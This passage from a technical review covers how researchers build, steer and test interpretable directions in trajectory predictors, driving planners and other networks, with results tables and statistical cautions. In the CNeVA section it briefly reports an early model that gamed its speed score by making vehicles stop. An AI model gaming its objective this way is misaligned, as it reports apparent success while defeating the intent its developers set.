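Huang and colleagues then checked whether nearby points produced similar manoeuvres. In a typical neighbourhood of 40 points, the most common label accounted for 72 per cent of the points, compared with 51 per cent in a GAN trained without this loss. Choosing widely spaced points also covered rare manoeuvres, such as turns, with fewer samples. The average displacement error over three seconds hardly changed, at 1.35 metres compared with 1.34.

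This method organises the latent space into regions but doesn't assign meanings to directions. The loss for the labels depends only on distances between points, so rotating the plane doesn't change it. Some direction may lead from decelerating to accelerating, but Huang and colleagues did not test for one.

### Which of two paths is faster?

A comparison can also include an order. Cao and colleagues used this in PrefCVAE, which trains a CVAE so that a larger value of its first latent dimension produces a faster path. The comparisons use paths that the model generates, so nobody has to label the recorded ones. For each road user, a training step works as follows:

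1. Draw two latent vectors with every number between 0 and 1, and call their first numbers $a$ and $b$, with $a < b$. Draw the other dimensions independently.
2. Decode both vectors with the same observed past.
3. Compute the average speeds of the two paths, $v_a$ and $v_b$, with a fixed program, which Cao and colleagues call the oracle.
4. Apply a penalty that is larger when the path from $b$ is the slower one.

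Cao and colleagues write the penalty as a cross-entropy between the oracle's preference and the order of the latent values, but show that it simplifies to

$$L = \frac{r-1}{r+1}\,\ln r \;\cdot\; \sigma\big(0.5\,(v_a - v_b)\big) + \text{constant}, \qquad r = \frac{b}{a}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and speeds are in metres per second. Suppose $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$. Leaving out the constant, the penalty is 0.61 if the path from $b$ is 2 metres per second slower than the path from $a$, and 0.22 if it is 2 metres per second faster. The factor in front depends on the ratio of the latent values, so the pair 0.1 and 0.2 counts about 26 times as much as the pair 0.7 and 0.8.

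The latent values are random draws that training cannot change, so training can lower the penalty only by changing the paths. The gradient passes from the penalty through the two speeds to the predicted positions, then into the decoder and the networks that process the past. The resulting updates lengthen the steps of the path from $b$ and shorten those of the path from $a$. The two vectors also differ in their other latent dimensions, so the model can order every pair correctly only if those dimensions have no effect on speed.

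The penalty acts on generated paths, so it addresses the problem in Pati and Lerch's melody model, where the decoder did not follow the order the encoder learned. PrefCVAE's encoder gets no gradient from the penalty, yet it learned the same order as the decoder. When Cao and colleagues generated paths with nine assigned values and encoded them again, the average code was within about 0.01 of the assigned value. They did not repeat this test with recorded trajectories.

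The models were trained on nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving. The table's speeds are the lowest and highest test-set averages as the first latent dimension rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Violations are road users for whom a higher value ever gave a slower path. The share of pairs is the proportion of pairs compared during training.

| Model | Latent dimensions | Share of pairs | Average speed (m/s) | Violations | ADE (m) |
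|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CVAE | 32 | 0% | 6.32–6.34 | 82.28% | 2.62 |
| PrefCVAE | 2 | 12.5% | 3.74–8.76 | 0.10% | 2.66 |
| PrefCVAE | 2 | 50% | 3.26–9.72 | 0.12% | 2.64 |
| PrefCVAE | 32 | 12.5% | 3.60–9.92 | 0.01% | 2.63 |
| PrefCVAE, penalty doubled | 8 | 12.5% | 3.10–12.00 | 0.01% | 2.83 |

These results are strong evidence that a CVAE can learn a nearly monotone speed control with little loss of accuracy. But the range of speeds depends partly on the settings. The penalty keeps pushing the two speeds apart until they differ by more than about 6 metres per second, and only the rest of the training objective counteracts it. A planner that uses the highest value therefore gets the fastest path this balance allows, which may not be realistic. Cao and colleagues did not test whether paths at the extremes are realistic.

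Training is also unreliable. Each row of the table shows the best of three runs. The average violation rate across all three was high for every share of pairs because some runs failed, with violation rates in the tens of per cent. An engineer can detect a failed run on validation data and start again, but three runs per setting are too few to estimate how often training fails.

The results also don't show that the control is selective. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) divide disentanglement into two properties. A dimension is *consistent* with speed if fixing it also fixes the speed, even when the other dimensions change. It is *restricted* to speed if changing it alone leaves every other factor unchanged. Neither property implies the other, and training on pairs ranked by one factor guarantees only consistency.

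For example, for the imaginary walkers whose turn depends on both latent dimensions, the first dimension determines speed completely, so it orders every pair correctly by speed. But raising it also turns the walker. PrefCVAE's penalty depends only on speed, so it would not discourage this turning. Cao and colleagues did not report how their speed dimension affected turning. According to Shu and colleagues' theory, supervision that made every dimension consistent with its own factor would also restrict each dimension to that factor.

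The comparison with the ordinary CVAE is also incomplete, because Cao and colleagues traversed only the first of its 32 latent dimensions. If the gradient of speed pointed in a random direction, its root-mean-square cosine with that axis would be only 0.18, so traversing the axis might barely change speed even if another direction changed it strongly. A fairer test would fit a linear probe on all 32 dimensions and traverse the direction it found. The two models also differ in their priors, since the ordinary CVAE computes its prior from the past and PrefCVAE uses a fixed one.

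Average speed is an unusually convenient factor because a program can compute it exactly and supply its gradient. Cao and colleagues are more interested in qualities such as aggressiveness, which people can compare more easily than they can measure. A human judgement has no gradient, so they suggest first training a model to imitate such judgements and then using that model as the oracle. They have not yet tested this approach, but it could work with few comparisons, since their best run succeeded with 5 per cent of the pairs when they doubled the penalty's weight. With 2.5 per cent, even the best run had violations for 39 per cent of road users.

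### Supplying the speed itself

In *Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks for Speed Control in Trajectory Simulation*, Julka, Sowrirajan and colleagues (2021) give the generator's decoder the desired speed at each time step, along with the current position. The discriminator also receives the speed, so it can reject a path that doesn't match. When nobody specifies a speed, another network forecasts it. Speed is therefore an ordinary input with a known meaning, and the random noise accounts for the remaining variation.

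To test whether the control extends to new speeds, they divided pedestrians into slow, medium and fast groups, trained the model on two groups and requested speeds from the third. The paths in their pictures become shorter or longer as requested, but they did not report how closely the speeds matched the request. Simulated pedestrians also came within 10 centimetres of each other more often than real ones, at rates of 0.13 to 0.28 per cent per frame, compared with at most 0.013 per cent in the recordings.

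In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) build a latent vector of driving preferences from measured values. Their system, Controllable Neural Variational Agents (CNeVA), scores each recorded trajectory on four "reward channels": safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. Each channel adds up penalties over time, with later moments counting slightly less. A high score for speed therefore means that the vehicle moved and turned slowly. To separate driving style from the situation, they subtract the average score of road users in the same map context, then put the four channels on a common scale.

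The latent vector follows from these scores by a formula. Lu and colleagues start with a standard Gaussian prior for $z$ and multiply it by $\exp(z \cdot g)$, where $g$ is the list of four scaled scores. This favours values of $z$ that give weight to the channels on which the vehicle did well. The result is another Gaussian with its mean moved to $g$, so

$$z = g + \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

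The latent vector $z$ is the list of scores plus random noise. If a score has a standard deviation of 1, its correlation with the matching latent dimension is about 0.7. Lu and colleagues do not claim that $z$ recovers what the driver was trying to achieve.

The generator is a flow-matching model, which gradually turns random noise into a trajectory. It receives $z$ as an input in addition to the noise. During training, the program often hides some or all of the four channels, so that a user can later set one and leave the others unspecified. The user can strengthen the effect through guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the model's outputs with and without $z$.

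To measure steering, Lu and colleagues set one channel to 1, hid the others and compared the new score with that of an unsteered trajectory generated from the same noise. The last column below divides the response by the standard deviation of the recorded scores. This ratio is only a rough guide for safety and staying on the road, because they changed how they calculated those two scores and may have measured the standard deviations before the change.

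| Channel | Change in score, no guidance | Change in score, with guidance | With guidance, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Staying on the road | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Speed | 3.21 | 8.15 | 0.6 |
| Acceleration | 4.19 | 8.76 | 1.7 |

Steering clearly works better for speed and acceleration than for safety and staying on the road. Trajectories steered for safety differed from those steered for staying on the road by only 0.10 metres on average, so these two controls do almost the same thing. The response for staying on the road also depends on how it is measured. It was +0.61 relative to other road users in the same context, but −0.12 on a direct measure of leaving the road and about zero for distance from the centre of the lane.

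The two larger effects are harder to interpret because Lu and colleagues describe the unsteered baseline as near zero on all channels, but their table gives it −3.33 for speed and +4.77 for acceleration. The baseline value for acceleration is larger than the effect of the acceleration channel without guidance. They also describe the responses as monotone, having tested settings of 1 and 5. All four responses were still positive at 5, but the response for staying on the road was 0.42, smaller than at 1. That drop is not much larger than the variation between random seeds.

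A large change in score can also be misleading. An early version of the model raised the speed score by 51.3, about six times as much as the final version did, largely by making vehicles stop. Their average speed fell to 61 per cent of the recorded average. Lu and colleagues call this reward hacking, although stopping is what a penalty on speed encourages. In the final version, vehicles kept 94.7 per cent of their recorded speed when the speed control was applied, so the control slows traffic only slightly at this setting.

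CNeVA scored 0.7145 for realism on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public benchmark for simulated traffic. The leading models score about 0.785, and vehicles that continue at constant velocity score 0.3985. CNeVA's score relied on guidance and on selecting the best of 128 samples. The steering tests didn't use that selection, so the score doesn't measure how realistic the steered traffic is.

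Other recent systems give the model a description of driving style. *PersonaDrive* (2026) uses written descriptions of nine driver types that vary in urgency and comfort, and in its examples more urgent drivers have longer paths. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a flow-matching model continuous style values that users can combine.

### Writing the decoder by hand

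Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Autoencoder-Based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction with an Interpretable Latent Space*, replaced the decoder with fixed equations. An ordinary neural network encodes three seconds of highway traffic into three numbers, and the equations turn these into the next five seconds of one vehicle's path:

$$x(t) = v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2} z_1 t^2, \qquad y(t) = z_2\big[\sigma(e^{z_3}(t - 2.5)) - \sigma(-2.5\,e^{z_3})\big].$$

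Here $v_0$ is the vehicle's last observed speed, and $x$ and $y$ are the distances forwards and sideways. The first latent dimension is the acceleration, the second sets the size and direction of the sideways movement, and the third determines how abrupt that movement is. The data needs no labels, because the encoder can only reduce the prediction error by supplying numbers that work in these equations.

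The first dimension meets most of the requirements for a speed control by design. Raising $z_1$ by 1 metre per second squared moves the vehicle 12.5 metres further forward after five seconds in every scene and does not change its sideways position. The effect of $z_2$ depends on $z_3$, so these two dimensions are less separate than their labels suggest. With $z_2 = 4$ metres, the vehicle moves 3.9 metres sideways in five seconds if $e^{z_3} = 2$, but only 1.2 metres if $e^{z_3} = 0.25$, because the lane change is then more gradual and still unfinished.

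The model's sideways error was at most about 2.85 metres in 95 per cent of cases, nearly the same as for an ordinary VAE with seven times as many trainable parameters. Neumeier and colleagues did not report the forward error, so we do not know how well the encoder predicts acceleration. The equations also prevent the model from representing a driver who brakes and then accelerates, or a vehicle following a bend. The researchers note that other kinds of road would need a more general decoder.

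### What a built-in meaning reveals about the model

A latent dimension trained to carry a chosen factor usually has a more reliable meaning than one labelled after looking at a few paths, because researchers choose the factor in advance and can measure how often changing the dimension fails to change the factor as intended. In Neumeier and colleagues' model, they can also read each dimension's effect from the equations.

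For the same reason, a built-in speed dimension is weak evidence of how the model would have represented movement without that training. PrefCVAE's low violation rate shows that the penalty worked, but not whether a CVAE trained only to predict traffic would have a speed direction. Mammen and colleagues' unlabelled speed dimension is better evidence on that question, though it controls speed less well.

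Adding the penalty barely changed the accuracy of Cao and colleagues' predictor. But with or without the penalty, the predictor was much less accurate than the original model they adapted, which reaches an average error of 1.86 metres with an additional sampling method. Adding the same control to a more accurate model might reduce its accuracy more.

Giving one dimension a meaning also leaves the rest of the model unexplained. PrefCVAE's other 31 dimensions have no labels, and even a fully labelled latent space describes only the prediction, not the reasons for it. If Neumeier and colleagues' encoder outputs an acceleration of −2 metres per second squared, an engineer can tell that the model predicts braking, but not which surrounding vehicles led to that prediction.

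## Do activations inside the network hold clearer directions?

Many current predictors have no compact latent vector. The networks that Taş and Wagner studied directly output six trajectories for each road user, so anyone looking for a speed direction has to search the hidden activations. Because the network computes these activations from the observed scene, they might also show which parts of the scene led to a prediction, which random noise cannot do.

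For the same reason, a speed direction among the activations is less surprising than one in Social GAN's noise. Adding it may make the later layers respond as if a pedestrian who had been walking at 1.4 metres per second had been walking at 1.6. The predicted pedestrian would then walk faster even if the network had learned only that people tend to keep their pace. Success or failure with activations is therefore not evidence for or against what Gupta and colleagues reported about noise.

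### A speed control for motion predictors

Taş and Wagner classed speeds below 25 kilometres per hour as low, 25 to 50 as moderate and above 50 as high, with a separate class for reversing. They counted a movement as a turn if the road user's orientation changed by more than 15 degrees in total. For acceleration, they divided the distance the road user covered by the distance it would have covered at its initial speed, and classed ratios below 0.9 as decelerating and above 1.1 as accelerating. They also classed road users, or "agents", by type, such as pedestrian or vehicle.

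Linear probes could recover these classes from the activations. In RedMotion, one of the three predictors, a probe identified the speed class correctly 94.5 per cent of the time on the Waymo Open Motion dataset. Always guessing "low" would be correct about 62 per cent of the time. But past speed is one of the inputs, so the network would have to discard it for the probe to fail.

Steering is a harder test. Taş and Wagner computed each control vector from the activations at the last observed time step, then added it to the activations at every observed time step. This amounts to editing the network's representation of the past. In one example, a car was turning left, and when they added a strong right-turn vector, the model predicted that the car would stand still. They suggest that the vector cancelled the observed left turn and left a "virtually stationary past".

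To measure the speed control, they varied the vector's strength and recorded the change in predicted speed, within 50 per cent either way. The table shows how closely this change followed the vector's strength.

| Dataset | Groups used to make the vector | Sparse autoencoder | Correlation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Low and high speed | No | 0.988 | 0.969 |
| Waymo | Low and high speed | Yes | 0.993 | 0.984 |
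| Waymo | Low and moderate speed | Yes | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Waymo | Moderate and high speed | Yes | 0.355 | −0.734 |
| Argoverse 2 | Low and moderate speed | No | 0.877 | 0.275 |

On the Waymo data, the response is almost linear. The sparse autoencoder improved it only slightly, but it also made the control convenient to use, since a strength of −50 reduces the speed by roughly 50 per cent. These results describe one calibration curve for the whole dataset, so they don't show how much the response varies between scenes. The phrase "on average" in Social GAN's caption had the same problem.

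The result for Argoverse 2, another public driving dataset, is much weaker, although the $R^2$ exaggerates the difference. An $R^2$ from the best-fitting straight line would equal the square of the correlation, which is 0.77, but a mismatch between the units of strength and the percentage change in speed apparently also lowers the published $R^2$. Another vector in the study, made with a different kind of autoencoder, had a correlation of 0.991 but an $R^2$ of −0.057, because its useful strengths were about a hundred times smaller.

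A more serious weakness is that the Argoverse 2 vector could not slow the predicted traffic by more than 3 per cent at any strength. Taş and Wagner also had to make it from the low and moderate speed classes, because the low and high classes did not give good results. They suspect the mix of traffic is the cause, since 51 per cent of the Argoverse 2 examples are stationary, compared with 28 per cent in the Waymo data. The speed probe was also less accurate on Argoverse 2, at 75 per cent, and they conclude that accurate probes go with precise control. Two trained models are little evidence for this, and Wu and colleagues, who compared methods on language models, found that probes could detect concepts very well and still steer badly.

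The fourth row of the table raises a different doubt, about whether one direction represents speed over the whole range. If it did, comparing moderate with high speeds should recover that direction just as comparing low with high speeds does, but the vector from the moderate-to-high comparison hardly worked. Perhaps the network represents differences among fast vehicles along another direction. Alternatively, the method may be the problem, because the first principal component can pick up unrelated variation when the difference between the two groups is small.

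### Three names for nearly one direction

Taş and Wagner also measured the angles between their control vectors. The table gives the angles in degrees for the vectors made without an autoencoder. The speed vector points from low to high speed, the acceleration vector from decelerating to accelerating, the turn vector from left to right, and the agent vector from pedestrian to vehicle.

| | Acceleration | Turn | Agent |
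|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 11.5 | 122.6 | 10.9 |
| Acceleration | | 126.8 | 6.8 |
| Turn | | | 128.7 |

Two random directions in a space of 128 dimensions are usually between 80 and 100 degrees apart, but the speed, acceleration and agent vectors all lie within 12 degrees of one another, so they point in almost the same direction. A step of one unit along the agent vector moves the activations 0.98 units along the speed vector. Removing the part of the acceleration vector that lies along the speed vector, as Shen and colleagues did to separate attributes of faces, leaves only a fifth of its length. The controls could still act differently if the network were far more sensitive to that remainder than to the shared part, but Taş and Wagner did not test for this. A sparse autoencoder brought two of the three pairs of vectors closer together and left the third almost unchanged.

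They expected the similarity, because accelerating vehicles end up faster and vehicles are faster than pedestrians. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the label "agent" misleading. Using this vector to turn a pedestrian into a car would mostly produce a faster pedestrian. Linear probes classified the type of road user more accurately than any other factor, so the activations probably do contain a direction that separates slow cars from pedestrians, but the control vector is a different direction.

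PCA may also have made the vectors more similar, because standard PCA discards the average difference between the two groups. If speed accounts for most of the remaining variation, the first component will lie close to the speed direction whichever groups are compared. Recomputing the vectors as differences between group averages would show how much of the similarity comes from PCA.

The turn vector is not independent of speed either. It is at 122.6 degrees to the speed vector, so one unit of "turn right" also moves the activations 0.54 units towards "slow", and one unit of "turn left" moves them as far towards "fast". In the example with the left-turning car, the left control made the car accelerate and the right control stopped it. Taş and Wagner attribute the acceleration to drivers speeding up as they leave a bend. The angle between the vectors may be a simpler explanation for both effects,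 but one example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Slower traffic on request

Taş and Wagner also used the speed vector to adapt a trained predictor to slower traffic. They stretched the first half of each recorded future in the Waymo validation data to the full length, so that every road user moved at half speed. RedMotion had not been trained on such traffic, and the best of its six predictions had an average displacement error of 3.27 metres. With the speed vector at a strength of −50, this error fell to 1.17 metres, and the share of cases in which all six predictions missed fell from 58 to 24 per cent. Strengths of −30 and −70 reduced the error to 1.69 and 1.81 metres.

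This confirms the calibration, because the setting that should halve the speed gave the lowest error on traffic at half speed. It is an easy test of adaptation, because the same change applied to everyone and the researchers knew its size in advance. Real changes in driving style would affect some situations more than others. Stretching the first half of each prediction in the same way would also compensate for the change without touching the activations, but Taş and Wagner did not report how well that works.

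### A planner that already receives the route

An end-to-end planner takes camera images and outputs a path for its own vehicle, with no separate modules for recognising objects. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small planner and looked for directions in its activations. The planner first computes a list of 384 numbers, called the query, from the last four seconds of the vehicle's motion and the route intent, an instruction to go straight, left or right. Four transformer blocks then add information from the front camera to the query. The planner generates 50 candidate paths from the final query and selects the one with the lowest predicted error.

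The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 384 features on the final query and grouped features that tended to be active in the same scenes. Four groups emerged, and the scenes that activated them most strongly showed slow driving straight ahead, fast driving straight ahead, slow left turns and slow right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route intent with 98.3 per cent accuracy.

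The researchers gave the planner the intent as an input, so the result shows only that the query still contains it after four blocks. The abstract describes this as recovery "without supervision", and the researchers did form the groups without labels. Most scenes also have the same intent. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent for straight, 92.9 for left and 86.4 for right, which implies that between about 78 and 89 per cent of scenes were straight. Always answering "straight" would therefore have been right for that share of scenes.

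Gagvani and colleagues were aware that the features might merely repeat the inputs, and tested for it. They ran the planner on 9,000 images, combining each with all three intents and with two driving histories, one stationary and one at a steady 6 metres per second. They then divided the variance of the features among the inputs:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Intent | 26.1% |
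| Driving history | 24.0% |
| Intent and history in combination | 16.9% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

The image therefore contributes to about a third of the variation, which supports their conclusion that the features aren't just copies of the intent and the history. The other two thirds don't depend on the image. These shares would change with other driving histories, since standing still and driving at 6 metres per second are very different.

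Next, the researchers compared what activates a feature with what the feature does. They used an image-editing program to change green traffic lights to red, or to add stop signs or pedestrians, and recorded how much each feature responded. They also raised each feature by hand and measured how much the planner braked. If a feature represents the need to stop, it should rise when the light turns red, and raising it by hand should increase braking. The feature's response and its effect on braking had the same sign in 61 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so the response to the edited image accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the effect on braking.

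According to the abstract, however, steering individual features "produces predictable, monotonic changes" in sideways movement, curvature and braking. The support for this comes from the best feature for each output:

| Output | Change, in standard deviations | Monotonicity | Scenes with a consistent response | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 0.72 | 0.94 | 100% | 0.72 |
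| Sideways displacement | 0.43 | 0.95 | 95% | 0.85 |
| Curvature | 0.47 | 0.51 | 64% | 0.74 |

Monotonicity here is the rank correlation between the strength of the change and the output, averaged over four settings. The last column divides the effect on the intended output by the total effect on all six measured outputs. The selectivity score used earlier instead divides the intended change by the sum of the unintended ones. On that score, braking gets about 2.5 and sideways displacement about 5.6.

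These features control braking and sideways displacement well, and the evidence is better than for most latent directions because the researchers counted how many scenes responded consistently. But they selected these features as the best of 340 and measured each one in the scenes where it was already most active. The abstract's wording fits the best features for braking and sideways displacement, but not those for curvature or the typical feature.

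Raising the best braking feature makes the vehicle brake, but a label based on its group's most typical scenes would be misleading. The group is for fast driving straight ahead, and those scenes involve slightly less braking than average.

### Switching features off

Motzkus and Bernhard used a sparse autoencoder to correct a planner's mistakes. The planner, GTRS, rates many candidate paths, with a separate output for each criterion, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. They placed an autoencoder with 256 features just before these outputs and traced how each feature influenced them. One feature negatively influenced several outputs, and two others were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene and scored the selected paths on the NAVSIM driving benchmark.

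| Measure | Autoencoder, unchanged | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No collisions at fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The planner became more cautious, making less progress but fewer errors. Its overall score was also higher than the 0.524 it achieved without any autoencoder. Autoencoders of the same type but different sizes, with no features switched off, gave scores between 0.418 and 0.552. The improved score is above that range, which suggests that switching off the three features had a real effect, but Motzkus and Bernhard did not report what happens when three other features are switched off.

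The researchers also did not describe what the three features represent. They chose the features by their influence on the outputs, so the experiment shows that one can improve a planner's behaviour without understanding the features involved. They did name other features, but one could tell little from the names about how the planner used them. For example, features that respond to a car ahead influenced every output, including the one for obeying traffic lights. The researchers suggest that the planner has learned a correlation, since cars often stop ahead of it at junctions.

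### World models and robots

A driving world model predicts how a scene will develop as well as what the vehicle should do. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, examined three of these models at three layers each. They compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions whose units are blocks of up to four directions, which can represent things a single direction can't. Heading might benefit from this because representing a circle takes at least two dimensions, but they did not test heading.

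They tested the units on 300 road images with automatically generated labels. Four of the eleven tests measured how well a single unit could mark the image regions that contain cars, large vehicles, roads or traffic lights. These were scored with F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. For dictionaries trained on the larger dataset, the average F1 was 0.24 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.35 for the best block version. Blocks therefore helped, but most single units were still poor object detectors. Other tests fitted linear probes to all the units together. These probes distinguished red from green lights and moving from stationary cars with an average balanced accuracy of 0.69 to 0.76, where guessing gives 0.5, so the information is present but spread over many units.

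Tao and colleagues also changed the activations of one model in two scenes where its plan led to a collision. In the first, they added a direction within a block that responds to the rears of cars, and the vehicle slowed and avoided a truck. In the second, they removed a block associated with roads, with a similar result. Both changes worked for three random seeds, two of which the researchers had not used when developing the changes.

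The first change was 10.3 times as large as the activations it modified, measured by overall length, and the second was 2.5 times as large. Changes this large give the later layers values far outside anything in training, so the vehicle may slow as a general reaction to disruption rather than in response to "car ahead". Tao and colleagues found both changes through an exploratory search in these same scenes. They present them as case studies, which is appropriate because two selected scenes can't support a broader claim.

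*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) reports that Swann and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements. Some of the features appeared only in particular recorded episodes, while others captured motions or meanings that recurred across tasks. In some cases, changing individual features steered the robot. Features tied to a single episode are a risk in trajectory models too, because someone who looks only at that episode can mistake such a feature for one that tracks a general behaviour.

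Rogers and colleagues asked whether features could predict failure. They ran one such model, OpenVLA, 500 times on ten household tasks, and it succeeded in 52 per cent of the attempts. A classifier that used 2,048 autoencoder features rated failed attempts as riskier than successful ones 81 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for one that used the raw activations. The autoencoder therefore barely improved prediction, but it made some of the predictive information easier to describe. Of the 30 attempts that activated one feature most strongly, 29 failed, and the robot was typically hovering almost motionless near the object it was supposed to pick up.

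Another model wrote descriptions of what the robot was doing when such features became active. When used to pick out new clips in which their features were active, the descriptions had an average detection score of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions taken from other features. One description scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Rogers and colleagues did not change any of these features, so hovering may cause failure or may only be a sign that the attempt has already gone wrong.

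### Are individual neurons a better place to look?

All these methods search for directions because researchers have long assumed that the individual numbers inside a network are hard to interpret. Work from 2026 on language and image models challenges that assumption. It concerns neurons, the hidden units in a transformer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each position in the input separately. In simplified form, such a layer computes

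$$a_i = \phi(r_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i\, w_i.$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $r_i$ determines what activates neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the output in proportion to its activation $a_i$. The function $\phi$ is nonlinear and acts on each neuron separately.

That last detail makes neurons different from the axes of Gaussian noise. A generator's first layer can absorb any rotation of its noise, so training should not strongly favor one set of axes. Rotating the neurons, however, changes what the layer computes. Suppose $\phi$ sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so that it turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate $(1, -1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(1.41, 0)$, which $\phi$ leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1, -1)$. Researchers call axes that the architecture singles out a privileged basis.

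A privileged basis can lead training to treat the axes differently from other directions, but it doesn't ensure that each axis has one meaning. The argument also applies only to neurons. No such function acts on each number in the sums that pass from one layer to the next, so later weights can absorb most rotations of those sums. Taş and Wagner added their control vectors to the outputs of whole modules, and Gagvani and colleagues analysed the query after a complete block, so neither study tested neurons.

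The older view was that privileged axes were not enough to make individual neurons interpretable. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers need a tool such as a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts.

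In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong even for the image model that had inspired it. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were in a version with later improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data. Cammarata therefore blames much of the confusion on fixable flaws in the architecture and on weak tools.

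Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in a language model responds to unrelated inputs about the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but contributes the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This figure covers single occasions, so a neuron could still contribute one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another.

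Other results concern how many neurons a network uses at a time. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computations as sparse autoencoders do. Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire published more technical evidence in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls neurons sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

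*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes how far this extends. It attributes to Cammarata the estimate that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, if we count positive and negative activations separately. It notes that the sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from one model, which kept its predictions nearly intact with only 7.8 per cent of the neurons in its selected components. In a test of 23 open models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many per word or word fragment as the smallest. Explaining one prediction might therefore involve thousands of neurons, even if each is easy to describe.

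For controlling a model, the effect of changing a neuron matters more than the neuron's description. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without labelled examples and used their output vectors to steer language models. The vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods, although classifiers trained on labelled examples were usually better at detecting harmful text.

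None of these studies examined a trajectory generator, and single neurons may represent speed less clearly than they represent names. A name is relevant to few sentences, whereas every moving vehicle has a speed, so a network might divide the range of speeds among many neurons. Social GAN's decoder also applies nonlinear functions to each unit separately, so the argument for a privileged basis applies to those units. That argument gives little reason to expect a speed axis in the Gaussian noise, where Gupta and colleagues reported their directions.

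## What can make a direction look meaningful when it is not?

Researchers usually find a speed direction by trying many axes, directions or features, keeping the best, and illustrating it with the scenes where its effect is clearest. Gagvani and colleagues, for example, picked their best steering features from 340. This kind of search can find a convincing direction even if nothing in the latent space corresponds to speed. Probes and interventions can mislead in other ways, but most of these errors are easy to control for.

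### The best of fifty directions

Suppose an engineer tests 50 directions, none of which has a consistent effect on speed. If each useless direction has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, 2.5 of them will pass on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

The engineer will therefore almost certainly find at least one false match to report. Testing the same directions for twelve factors, as many as Mammen and colleagues measured, would produce about 30 false matches.

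*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers deliberately tested many small brain regions without correcting for the number of tests. As a result, when they showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner, they found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The 2025 paper describes a similar exercise with BERT, a language model, after its weights were replaced with random numbers. Some principal components of its activations still correlated significantly, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, with whether a film review was positive.

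The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so for 50 directions a 5 per cent threshold becomes 0.1 per cent. Suppose the test counts how many of 20 scenes show the same change in speed, faster or slower, along a direction. At least 15 scenes must show the same change to pass the 5 per cent threshold, and at least 18 to pass the 0.1 per cent threshold.

No such correction exists for pictures chosen by eye. If a useless direction looks like a speed control in one scene out of ten, a researcher with a thousand scenes can find about a hundred pictures that make it look meaningful. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the direction in one set of scenes and picking the pictures at random from another. Measuring the effect in new scenes also corrects the estimate of its size. The best of 50 useless directions typically appears to have an effect of more than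 two standard errors in the scenes used to choose it, but on average has no effect in new ones.

### What would a simpler or untrained model show?

A probe's score needs baselines, because PCA tracked speed almost as well as the highway VAE's best speed dimension. Random vectors show how well the probe can fit noise. A simple compression such as PCA shows how much any good summary of the data would reveal. An untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of the score comes from the inputs and the architecture alone.

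*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the last baseline into a formal test. Run the whole analysis on $B$ networks with random weights, count the number $m$ that score at least as well as the trained one, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{B + 1}.$$

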